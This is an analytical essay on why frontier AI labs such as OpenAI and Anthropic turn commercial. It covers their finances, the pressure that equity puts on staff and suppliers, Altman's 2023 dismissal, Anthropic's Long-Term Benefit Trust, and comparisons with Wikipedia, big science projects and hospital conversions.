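Capturing value means making a profit, however, and the two companies' results differ widely. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, spending more than two dollars for each dollar of revenue. Anthropic's operating loss was $567 million. It had a 15% margin on its own adjusted measure, which excludes share-based pay and some other costs. That measure is generous, since shares are part of its researchers' pay.

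Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but this is a very poor measure of how its business performed. About $72.4 billion of the loss was an accounting charge, recorded because notes that convert into Anthropic shares had become more valuable.

By a strict definition, neither lab had captured any value by the autumn of 2026, although Anthropic was close. But their operating losses include spending on future models, so a lab could lose money overall while making a good margin on the models it already sells.

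Most people who use ChatGPT do not pay for it. It has 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, including business subscriptions, or about one in twelve (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). In February OpenAI had 900 million weekly users, more than 50 million individual subscribers and more than 9 million paying business users (DoNews, *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*). Counting individuals and businesses together, the number of paying users therefore rose by roughly 70% in nine months.

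EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reported that OpenAI's sales were running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November. That is about $3.50 a month for each weekly user. Even if all of it came from paying subscribers, they would pay only about $42 a month on average, and the actual average must be lower because OpenAI also sells access to software developers.

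Prices have been falling as well. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) credited OpenAI's recovery partly to "aggressive price cuts", made after it had fallen behind Anthropic by some measures. The timing suggests that competition played a part, though a price cut alone does not prove it, because a seller with no rivals would also gain by cutting a price it had set too high. OpenAI's revenue growth then stalled. Its annualised revenue was the same at the end of November as two months earlier, and its quarterly performance was running almost 20% below its own projections.

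Businesses will presumably keep paying for AI only if it makes them more productive, and so far the national statistics show little sign that it does. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, published in November, the former White House economist Furman (2026) calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". This was his judgement rather than a measurement, since his simulation covered investment and share prices but not productivity.

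*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a broader review by Federal Reserve economists, reached a similar conclusion. It found that AI's effect on overall productivity growth appeared small, and that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. The economists thought the recent rise in productivity growth probably had causes that predated the spread of generative AI.

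The national productivity figures are weaker evidence against the value of AI than they may seem, because customers could be getting their money's worth without the gains being visible there. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter, or $108 billion at an annual rate. Furman's figures imply an American economy of about $34 trillion, so the two labs' worldwide sales equal roughly 0.3% of it. Small gains are harder to reconcile with a $2 trillion valuation, unless much larger gains are on the way.

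The revenue figures make it very plausible that labs can capture part of what people would pay. But they do not let us infer a particular lab's potential gain directly from the value of AI. For example, if Google gave away a model as good as ChatGPT, users would be better off but OpenAI would be much poorer.

### Valuable things that people gave away

Some of the most useful inventions of the last century made little or no money for the people behind them. These cases are evidence against the claim that value creates commercial pressure only if those people could have made a lot of money, had some use for it, and turned it down.

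**The World Wide Web** mostly fails this test. Tim Berners-Lee invented it at CERN, the European physics laboratory, which put the software in the public domain in April 1993. CERN could not have charged much for it, because the Web was useful only if many people published and read pages, and a fee would have driven them away. Developers had recently begun to abandon Gopher, a competing system for finding documents online, after the University of Minnesota announced that it would charge some users.

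CERN did not need the money either, because European governments paid for its research. Berners-Lee is a better counterexample. He considered starting a Web company but instead founded an organisation to maintain common standards. He could probably have become rich, as Netscape's founders did when the browser company listed its shares in 1995, though he would have earned his money from products built on the Web rather than from owning the Web.

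**The Salk polio vaccine** is an even weaker counterexample, despite its fame. When a television interviewer asked Jonas Salk in 1955 who owned the patent, he said the people did, and added, "Could you patent the sun?" But lawyers for the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, the charity that funded his work, had already looked into a patent. They concluded that the vaccine would not qualify because too much of the method was already known (Jane Smith, *Patenting the Sun*, 1990).

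Salk's research did not depend on sales. Millions of Americans gave small sums to the foundation, which paid for the work and for a field trial involving more than a million children. Drug companies then made and sold the vaccine. Salk may well have refused a patent if he could have had one, but he never had to make that choice.

Wikipedia became one of the most visited websites in the world and could have earned a great deal from advertising, but the people running it chose not to carry any. It began in 2001 as a project of Bomis, a small internet company run by Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales. In 2002 many of the volunteers who wrote the Spanish edition left to start their own encyclopedia, partly because they feared that Wikipedia would carry advertisements. Wales ruled out advertising later that year, and in 2003 he handed the site to a nonprofit, the Wikimedia Foundation.

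Wikipedia's volunteers had unusual power over the organisation because they wrote the articles without pay, and the licence allowed anyone to copy the whole encyclopedia and continue it elsewhere. Advertising might have driven them away. Engineers at an AI lab can also leave, but they cannot take the model with them, and many own shares that rise in value when the lab earns more.

Since 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation has sold fast, large-scale access to Wikipedia's contents to companies such as Google, though this brings in only a small part of its budget. It has still kept advertising off the site for more than two decades, which is strong evidence that an organisation can resist commercial pressure for a long time.

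Resisting monetisation was also cheap for the foundation. It spent about $180 million in the year to June 2024, less than OpenAI now takes in every two days, and donations from readers covered most of it.

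## How the prospect of profit acts on investors, staff and suppliers

Employees, investors and cloud companies own claims on profits that OpenAI and Anthropic have yet to make. The Wikimedia Foundation, by contrast, has no shareholders, so nobody lost money when it turned down advertising.

Shares in a lab already have a price, based on what buyers expect them to pay in future. Suppose an engineer holds $5 million of a lab's shares, and the lab postpones a model for safety reasons. If buyers then value the lab 10% lower, her shares lose $500,000 in value. This gives her an immediate reason to oppose the delay, even though the model would not have earned anything for another year.

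Her influence, and anyone else's, depends on what they can withhold, whether that is labour, computers, votes or the next round of funding.

### Amoral drift

*Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) describes "amoral drift", a process in which a company can lose its social commitments even if most of its shareholders support them.

Suppose a founder sells her company to the public, and its new board must choose between two ways of making the product. The clean way earns $100 a share and harms nobody. The dirty way earns $150 a share but causes pollution that costs other people $60 a share. Clean production is better for society, because the dirty way's net benefit is only $90 a share.

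If the board held a vote, a shareholder who counts each dollar of harm to others as a loss of *λ* dollars to herself would choose clean production when 100 > 150 − 60*λ*, or when *λ* is more than 5/6. In general, *λ* must exceed the extra profit from dirty production divided by the harm it does. This is a demanding condition, but suppose most shareholders meet it.

Hart and Zingales assume that people count harm only when they feel responsible for it. A bidder who cares only about money can take advantage of this:

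1. The shares trade at $100, because buyers expect the board to choose clean production.
2. The bidder offers $120 for any share, however many people sell. He adds that if he gets more than half of the shares, he will force everyone else out at $110.
3. A small shareholder works out what she should do. If the bid fails, she will have sold at $120 and can buy back at $100. If it succeeds, she will have received $120 instead of $110. She is better off selling in both cases.
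4. Her few shares will almost certainly not decide the outcome, so she hardly feels responsible for the pollution.
5. The other shareholders reason in the same way and sell. The bidder switches to dirty production and makes $30 a share.

The same shareholder would have voted against him. She votes as if her vote were decisive, because otherwise it makes no difference, but she sells knowing that her sale will change almost nothing.

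The process does not work in reverse, because someone who bought the dirty company at $150 a share and cleaned it up would own shares worth $100. People who care about pollution would each prefer somebody else to take that loss. Even without a bid, directors who fear a takeover may choose dirty production to keep their jobs. Many also believe, wrongly in Hart and Zingales's view, that the law requires them to maximise the share price.

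Hart and Zingales acknowledged that takeovers of this kind had become rare. Delaware's courts have made it hard to force out remaining shareholders at a lower price, and a common defence called a poison pill effectively makes a bidder win a vote first.

The takeover explanation fits AI labs even less well. A group led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI in February 2025, and Altman rejected the offer at once. The nonprofit controlled the company, so Musk could not bypass the board by buying control from many small shareholders. At Anthropic, the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust between them choose every director, so a bidder could buy all the shares on the market without gaining control. If the prospect of profit influences these labs, it must do so mainly in some other way.

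### Staff and suppliers with a stake

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that the labs protected themselves against the wrong people. They limited their shareholders' power but gave large stakes to employees and cloud companies, which they cannot do without. A lab can carry on as before when a shareholder sells, but it may not survive if its researchers leave.

Equity also changes what employees want. A risky product launch might have a 90% chance of raising a lab's value by half and a 10% chance of making the lab worthless. An engineer who receives only a salary gains nothing if the launch succeeds and could lose her job if it fails, so she has reason to oppose it. If she also holds $4 million of shares, she has a 90% chance of gaining $2 million and a 10% chance of losing $4 million. Her expected gain on the shares is $1.4 million, which gives her a strong reason to support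 the launch.

Labs pay in equity partly because young companies have little cash and banks are reluctant to lend to them. That equity can become worth far more than a salary. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), Ilya Sutskever testified that he had turned down $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI, and that his stake was now worth about $7 billion.

Microsoft invested in OpenAI, supplied it with cloud computing and sold its technology. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that Microsoft earned money from OpenAI's cloud computing payments, a share of OpenAI's profits and its own equity investment, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026). Microsoft also had a right to take part in major OpenAI decisions that affected Microsoft's sales of the technology. Luciano-Adams (2026) reported in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial,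 Defends Partnership with OpenAI* that a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board put the company's target return at $92 billion on an investment of $13 billion.

Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access to its servers. This dependence gave Microsoft great power over OpenAI, but using that power would have damaged Microsoft's own investment.

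### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Investors and staff had no legal power to reverse the decision. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

Helen Toner, one of those directors, testified that there was "no one single cause". She described a pattern of behaviour concerning Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight, according to Click2Houston's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk, nobody has more to lose than OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2026). Sutskever, also on the board, had written a report for the other directors that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever had been considering his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’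 OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

The main threat to the board came from the staff. On November 20, more than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. If they had left, the board would have controlled a company that could not do its work.

**A pending share sale** gave OpenAI's staff a financial reason to want Altman back. They had had few chances to sell their shares, and the venture capital firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of them. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that after Altman's dismissal, outside investors were withdrawing from such deals and considering valuing OpenAI's equity at zero. After Altman returned, the sale went ahead and closed in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, nearly three times the previous year's $29 billion.

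This shows that the staff had a motive, but not that the motive explains what they did. More than nine in ten signed, so the signatories must have included people with little equity as well as people with a lot. Some may have been loyal to Altman, and others may have feared for their jobs or gone along with their colleagues. Hart and Zingales did not write about staff, but their point about responsibility may also apply here, because someone who signs after hundreds of colleagues has little reason to feel that her signature will decide the future of AI safety.

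Sutskever's actions fit the theory poorly. He left OpenAI in May 2024, so he had probably earned much of his stake by November 2023, yet he voted to dismiss Altman that month. The reason he gave for then changing sides did not concern his shares. He testified that he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called his reversal "a Hail Mary", meaning a desperate last attempt.

Microsoft made employees' threat to leave believable. By November 18, its lawyers were preparing papers to set up a new company for the departing team, and Nadella offered a job to anyone who left. Employees who might have hesitated to resign alone could now move together. Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus" for the board and "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats".

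Nadella said he did not want the staff to start a separate company or join a competitor. He also vetoed some candidates for OpenAI's new board and approved others, and he proposed mostly general business leaders. "I didn't think the challenge was safety," he testified. Bret Taylor, who now chairs the OpenAI Foundation, said that the outgoing directors had technically appointed the new ones. Both accounts can be true, because Microsoft helped to choose the nonprofit's directors without having a vote.

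*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* puts more weight on Microsoft's control of OpenAI's computers. The testimony suggests that the job offer mattered more.

A simpler explanation is that the directors handled the dismissal badly. They gave Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, almost no warning. Nadella said he could not get clear reasons from them and called the episode "amateur city", according to Courthouse News. The directors had Sutskever's report but gave the staff only a vague public statement. Altman later blamed "misunderstandings" and denied trying to deceive the board. He and Nadella both had an interest in making the directors look incompetent, but the directors did fail to explain the dismissal publicly.

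Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that an independent review later concluded the board acted because of a breakdown in trust, not worries about AI safety. This makes the episode a weaker example of amoral drift, because if the directors did not dismiss Altman for putting profit above safety, his return was not simply a victory for profit.

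The board's poor handling of the crisis and the financial interests at stake probably both contributed to its defeat. The board's silence gave employees a reason to side with Altman, the share sale gave many of them another, and Microsoft's offer then made it easy to act on either. The board might have won if it had explained itself and spoken to Microsoft first. But a safeguard is fairly weak if it works only when directors manage a crisis well against people who stand to lose millions.

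### Investors who can ask for their money back

Investors without votes can still attach conditions to their money, so *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* goes too far when it calls the threat from traditional shareholders at these labs "virtually nonexistent".

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion. According to press reports, the investors could reclaim their money if OpenAI did not become a for-profit company within two years. SoftBank later threatened to cut its investment if OpenAI had not done so by the end of 2025.

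By October 2026 OpenAI would have spent much of the $6.6 billion on computers and salaries, so it would have had to find new investors to repay the old ones, just after failing to deliver the structure that investors wanted. A repayment condition like this can influence a board for two years even if nobody uses it.

OpenAI's leaders agreed to these terms and may not have minded them much, because a deadline gave them an argument against anyone, inside or outside the organisation, who wanted to wait. OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, in time for both deadlines. The terms help to explain the timing, but they did not give investors everything, since the nonprofit kept control of the company.

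### Paying people differently

One response to superstakeholders is to change what they own. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests paying employees in performance share units, which turn into shares, typically after three years. Employees would receive more shares if the lab met its safety goals and fewer if it had accidents.

Someone would have to measure safety, and that person would then control everyone's pay. The chapter recommends an outside referee, because a board that had itself drifted from the mission could set easy targets. A harder problem is that some harms may appear long after the three years. The lab could make staff wait longer for their shares, but it would then struggle to recruit.

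A lab could also borrow money and pay its staff and suppliers in cash. Legal scholars have designed bonds that a company need not repay if it meets its social goals, and cheap loans that turn into shares if its founders abandon the mission. Existing shareholders would lose money if the company drifted from its mission, so they would have a reason to prevent it. But few investors with billions of dollars want to buy bonds with such poor returns.

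### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Hart and Zingales wrote that a founder can protect a company's mission by keeping control through special voting shares, writing the mission into the charter, or appointing like-minded directors who choose their own successors. They doubted that courts could enforce a mission statement, and warned that directors whom nobody can remove may keep incompetent managers in place.

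Anthropic has used versions of all three. Its charter states a public benefit, but Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that being a public benefit corporation does not make directors accountable to the public. The company therefore added the Trust.

The prospectus that Anthropic filed before its listing describes five classes of shares:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
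|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of directors | No |
| F | The seven founders, through a company they own | 50.1% of votes on general matters | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The Trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders' votes decide the other three. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. As of late October 2026, four of the five trustee seats were filled, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). Neil Shah, a global health specialist, chaired the Trust. The other trustees were Ben Bernanke, former head of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

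In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic's trustees look like a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also said he had not seen any explicit rule that leaves decisions such as the release of a dangerous model to the board. If no such rule exists, the trustees can replace directors who approve a reckless release, but may be too late to prevent it.

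Stockholders can override the Trust if a large enough majority agrees. The Trust's designers wrote that this power protects stockholders' interests and that the required majority grows as the technology becomes more powerful (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). In May 2026 Fried and Reiter noted that the full details were still not public. A writer known as loops found no such power in the charter in force before the listing (*Anthropic's corporate structure*, 2026). That charter let stockholders convert the Trust's shares into ordinary ones only if the Trust agreed, so loops concluded that the override must be in the unpublished trust agreement.

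Who can remove the Trust depends on the size of the majority required. If the founders' 50.1% counts towards it, outside investors cannot remove the Trust without them. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. Employees also have a smaller check on it. A board committee can reject the Trust's choice for one of its four seats, or its removal of that director without cause, and put the decision to a staff vote.

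These arrangements protect the Trust quite well against outside shareholders, but much less against superstakeholders, the people able to overrule it. Anthropic's employees could also repeat the threat that OpenAI's staff made in 2023, and its cloud partners, even without votes, could still use their control of its computers.

The Trust may also be better protected against trustees who are too cautious than against trustees who neglect safety. Anthropic's legal advisers say that the company and sufficiently large groups of long-term stockholders can sue to enforce the trust agreement. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that stockholders might sue trustees who hurt the company, but are unlikely to sue trustees who let it make money unsafely.

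### Guardians who do too much

Most critics worry that people such as Anthropic's trustees will give in to commercial pressure. Fried and Reiter agree that they could, but argue that these "mission guardians" may also do too much. Investors cannot easily remove them, and nobody can measure how well they serve humanity, so nobody can reward them for doing it well. They may therefore hurt both investors and the mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

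The main example is Ben & Jerry's, the American ice cream company. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought it in 2000, the two companies set up a board of independent directors who would choose their own successors. These directors could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission, while Unilever controlled operations and finance. For about twenty years, the board and Unilever settled their disagreements in private.

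In July 2021 the directors of Ben & Jerry's announced, against Unilever's wishes, that the company would not renew the licence of the business that sold its ice cream in Israel, because they believed these sales conflicted with its social mission. Opponents organised boycotts, several American states sold their Unilever investments, and Ben & Jerry's and Unilever went to court. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, more than Ben & Jerry's was worth, though Fried and Reiter do not separate the effect of the dispute from other causes.

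The directors' attempt to end the sales led Unilever to give the Israeli company everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently in 2022. Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The board nearly wiped out the investors in November 2023, and several safety-minded researchers, including Sutskever, later left and started competing companies. In their view, the directors may have made OpenAI less safe. They think a similar collapse is less likely at Anthropic because investors can use an override to remove the trustees, and trustees who know this will be more careful. They call the override a "kill switch" and admit that it also makes the trustees more likely to do too little.

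Fried has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected with one of these disputes. That does not make the argument wrong. But it rests on only three companies, which is weak evidence, and Fried and Reiter do not claim that such guardians always fail.

The failures at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI may also support a different lesson. Both boards had a legal right to decide but too little practical power to enforce their decisions. Ben & Jerry's directors lost because Unilever could still give the Israeli company the rights it needed, and OpenAI's directors lost because the staff could leave together for Microsoft. A kill switch does not fix this lack of power, and it gives more leverage to people who may already be strong enough to win.

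Fried and Reiter could reply that sensible guardians do not start fights they will lose, which is a fair criticism of OpenAI's directors. But public failures are much easier to count than quiet successes. Nobody outside Unilever knows how often, during those twenty years, it gave way to Ben & Jerry's directors or dropped a plan because it expected them to object.

Companies controlled by foundations, which are more common in Europe, offer some wider evidence. Studies discussed in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* found that they do relatively well financially, and suggest that keeping a foundation's directors separate from the company's managers helps the foundation resist the profit motive. Fried and Reiter reply that the missions of well-known examples, such as the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk, rarely conflict with profit. An AI lab, by contrast, could have to withhold its most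 valuable product to fulfil its mission.

OpenAI has much less separation than these studies recommend. When Luciano-Adams reported on the trial in May 2026, all of the Foundation's voting directors also sat on the company's board except Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's safety committee. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who serve on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". In September the Foundation added Paul Christiano, who attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

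Even guardians with real power over their own lab cannot control other labs. Fried and Reiter expect that if Anthropic's trustees or OpenAI's Foundation turned down a profitable but dangerous product, companies without guardians would rush to sell it.

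## The cost of frontier AI and the limits of donated money

Even a lab whose directors and staff cared only about its mission would have to pay for computers and salaries. The cost explanation for monetisation depends on how far these expenses exceed what donors will give.

### The funding gap

The funding gap is what an organisation must spend to pursue its aim, minus what it can raise without selling products or shares. If a lab must spend $10 billion a year and receives $0.2 billion in donations and grants, its gap is $9.8 billion, and donors cover only 2% of the cost.

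Even $0.2 billion a year would be hard to raise. OpenAI received a total of about $137 million in donations over its first four years, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). The Gates Foundation, one of the world's largest charities, spends roughly $9 billion a year on all its work, which would not quite pay for this one lab. An endowment that paid out 5% a year would need $200 billion to fund the lab. The OpenAI Foundation's stake of about $167 billion comes close, but it is worth that much only because OpenAI sells products and has investors.

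A lab's costs can outgrow its donations very quickly. Suppose a lab starts with costs of $50 million a year and donations of $100 million. If its costs triple and its donations grow by 20% each year, costs overtake donations within a year. After five years, the lab needs about $12 billion a year and receives $249 million.

How much a lab must spend also depends on what it is trying to do. EleutherAI has an annual budget of less than $3 million and has stopped trying to build the largest open models because others with far more money are doing so. Mike Kubzansky, who runs the philanthropic organisation Omidyar Network, told the Chronicle that donors "can't play on the capital expenditure turf" but can pay for things like tools to audit AI models. Cost therefore explains the pull towards monetisation only for organisations that insist on working at the frontier.

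### Why nonprofits are short of capital

A nonprofit cannot sell shares, so it depends on donations, loans and savings. Hansmann argued in *The Rationale for Exempting Nonprofit Organizations from Corporate Income Taxation* (1981) that all three may fall short.

Donations fall short partly because people can benefit from a charity's work without donating. This problem is near its worst for a lab that promises to benefit all of humanity, because a donor gains no more from safe AI than anyone else does.

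Lenders want assets they can seize and sell if the borrower fails to pay. They rarely finance an entire project even for ordinary companies, and Hansmann thought they were even more cautious with nonprofits. Suppose a nonprofit borrows $1 billion for a project with a 20% chance of success, and the lender can recover $200 million if it fails. To break even on average, the lender must collect $4.2 billion if the project succeeds (0.2 × $4.2 billion + 0.8 × $0.2 billion = $1 billion). Such a loan is close to a bet on the borrower's profits. Hansmann pointed out that a loan flexible enough to suit very risky projects might resemble shares so closely that the borrower would no longer count as a nonprofit.

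AI labs have little to offer lenders as security. A model that turns out worse than its competitors may be worth almost nothing, and labs rent many of their computers. The chips they own go out of date quickly. The performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023, according to *Trends in AI*, a set of statistics from the research group Epoch AI. At that rate, $300 million of new chips would match the performance of chips that cost $1 billion three years earlier. This is only a rough guide to what a lender could recover, because a shortage can keep old chips expensive.

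Savings grow with demand, so they are useful to a nonprofit that already has customers, and they reassure lenders. But a lab must train a model before it can sell it, and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has called the upfront cost "really big", R&D World reported. Even the most profitable companies are running short of savings to cover it. In June 2026, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle were together on course to spend more on equipment and buildings by the third quarter than their businesses brought in, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

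If Hansmann is right, nonprofits should lose market share in industries that grow quickly. He found some evidence of this in American health care. Nonprofits ran a smaller share of private nursing homes in states where the elderly population had grown fastest, and for-profit hospitals gained market share in the 1960s where the population was rising. He thought access to capital was the most natural explanation, but allowed that nonprofit managers may be less eager to expand.

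He also believed that many nonprofit hospitals had more capital than they could use well, so the shortage is far from universal. Nonprofits in a settled industry with steady income may have little trouble raising it. Frontier labs are in a very different position. Anthropic's spending on computing, for example, has been growing fourfold every year.

### What the labs spend

Zitron (2026) was the first to report OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Revenue was about $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*), so costs exceeded revenue by about $21 billion. Roughly half of the total costs were payments to Microsoft.

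A lab with no customers would avoid some of that spending, because it would not need to advertise or run computers for users. OpenAI spent $5.7 billion on sales and marketing and $19.2 billion on research and development, according to *OpenAI财务数据* (杨, 2026). But the research and development spending alone was nearly twice the $10 billion in the worked example.

Costs have risen sharply since then. Epoch AI reported that Greg Brockman testified at the Musk trial that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic's total spending rose from $10.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17.5 billion in the third, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Computing made up nearly $10 billion of the third-quarter total.

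| Spending | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, total costs | $12.5 billion (2024) | $34 billion (2025) |
| OpenAI, computing | About $17 billion (2025) | $50 billion (forecast for 2026) |
| Anthropic, computing | $433 million (2023) | Nearly $10 billion (third quarter of 2026) |
| One final training run | $4.6 million (OpenAI's GPT-3, 2020) | Hundreds of millions of dollars (2026) |

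Final training runs are a small part of the computing cost of developing frontier AI. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, but only about $500 million of it on the final runs that produced its released models. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that OpenAI never released. They found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, where final runs took about 23% and 12% of research computing spending.

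The Chinese lab DeepSeek put the training cost of one of its models at about $6 million, which some nonprofits could afford, but stated that this covered only the final run and not its earlier research and experiments. The figure therefore doesn't show that frontier AI is cheap. A lab that follows the frontier instead of setting it can skip many of the experiments by copying what others have discovered.

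Estimates differ on how fast training costs are rising. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that costs had doubled or tripled every year for eight years, and projected runs of more than $1 billion by 2027. Epoch AI currently puts growth at 3.5 times a year, which roughly matches its estimates that computing per run grows fivefold each year while computing per dollar grows 1.49 times. A chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier* shows only a tenfold rise between GPT-4 in March 2023 and July 2026, or about a doubling each year. This lower figure may partly reflect missing data, because labs now publish less about how they train their models.

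Data centres are the largest single investment. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre, which draws roughly enough power for a million American homes, costs $38 billion to build and equip and another $0.9 billion a year to run. Labs can spread the cost by renting computing power, but Techopedia reported that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month for it. One month's rent is about nine times what OpenAI received from donors in four years.

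**Researchers' pay** is a smaller cost but a particularly awkward one for a nonprofit, which would need to find cash where OpenAI could issue shares. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's pay in shares averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year, across some 4,000 people. That comes to $6 billion, or 30 times the donations in the worked example. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

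Pay also affects labs that do not compete at the frontier. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that employees who left EleutherAI for companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tripled or quadrupled their pay. Ted Schmitt of Ai2 told the newspaper that a sense of purpose helps keep costs down, but "only goes so far".

Epoch AI estimates that, of Anthropic's $9.7 billion of costs in 2025, $4.1 billion went on computing for research, $2.7 billion on computing for customers, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. These figures are fairly rough because they rest on press reports rather than published accounts.

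### Four combinations of value and cost

This table compares AI with other kinds of work to help separate the effect of cost from that of value. Value here means what a seller could hope to earn, which may be far less than what the work is worth to society.

| | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Low market value** | A local history society, which can live on members' dues | Particle accelerators and space telescopes, which governments fund |
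| **High market value** | Wikipedia, which can live on donations | Frontier AI, which investors and customers fund |

The James Webb Space Telescope cost about $10 billion, as much as the imaginary lab needs in a year. NASA and the European and Canadian space agencies paid for it. Astronomers could not have raised the money from investors, because selling pictures of distant galaxies would not have earned them a return. Private donors have funded large telescopes on the ground, including the Keck telescopes in Hawaii, but those cost far less.

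Governments sometimes stop funding large science projects. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas, after spending about $2 billion on it. By then the estimated cost had passed $11 billion. The physicists did not turn the project into a company and sell shares to fill the funding gap, because the project had nothing to sell.

A high cost is therefore not enough to turn an organisation commercial. Wikipedia's example suggests that high value is not enough either, at least when donors can cover the costs and the people in charge are determined to stay non-commercial. Four examples prove very little, and they differ in many other ways, such as the ability of Wikipedia's volunteers to leave and take the whole encyclopedia with them. Still, it is hard to explain why the accelerator stayed non-commercial without considering value,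 or why Wikipedia did without considering cost.

An organisation with a funding gap can also leave the frontier. When the cost rose, universities mostly stopped trying to build the largest models and did not become AI companies. In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) argue that the data, computing power and talent needed for advanced AI have moved leading research into private companies. They think universities cannot compete there and should concentrate on judging the quality of research and making knowledge trustworthy.

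OpenAI's computing in 2026 alone would cost about twice NASA's annual budget. Governments could in principle fund frontier AI, as they do particle accelerators, but they have little reason to spend that much on a technology that investors are eager to fund.

### Why hospitals and health insurers converted

Many more nonprofits have become for-profit businesses in American health care than in AI. Since the 1970s, hundreds of nonprofit hospitals and a number of health insurers have converted. Typically, a company buys the nonprofit's assets, and the money goes to a charitable foundation.

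The economists John Goddeeris and Burton Weisbrod examined these changes in *Conversion from Nonprofit to For-Profit Legal Status* (1998). Access to capital is one reason to convert, but they also considered another, which is that managers can get around the nondistribution constraint by turning a nonprofit into a company and buying its assets for less than they are worth. A board's statement that it needs capital is therefore weak evidence that it does.

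Health maintenance organisations (HMOs), which provide medical care to members for a fixed fee, fit the capital explanation quite well. The federal government gave nonprofit HMOs grants and loans in the 1970s, then withdrew this support in the early 1980s while the industry was expanding rapidly. *D* fell as *K* rose, and many HMOs converted over the following years. But managers of several California HMOs bought them for a small fraction of what investors later thought they were worth, so greed may also explain some of these conversions.

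**Hospitals** more often converted because they were in financial trouble. In *Converting Hospitals from Not-for-Profit to For-Profit Status* (2000), David Cutler and Jill Horwitz counted about 330 conversions since 1970, out of roughly 5,000 hospitals. They studied two closely, in Wichita and Denver, and attributed them to financial concerns and the boards' outlook. Frank Sloan, Jan Ostermann and Christopher Conover (2003) found that hospitals tended to have low profit margins before they converted.

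A lack of shares cannot fully explain this. Nonprofit hospitals can borrow cheaply by issuing tax-exempt bonds, and financially healthy ones have done so for decades. A failing hospital cannot borrow much, whatever its legal form. For failing hospitals, selling to a chain was closer to a rescue than to a way to pay for growth.

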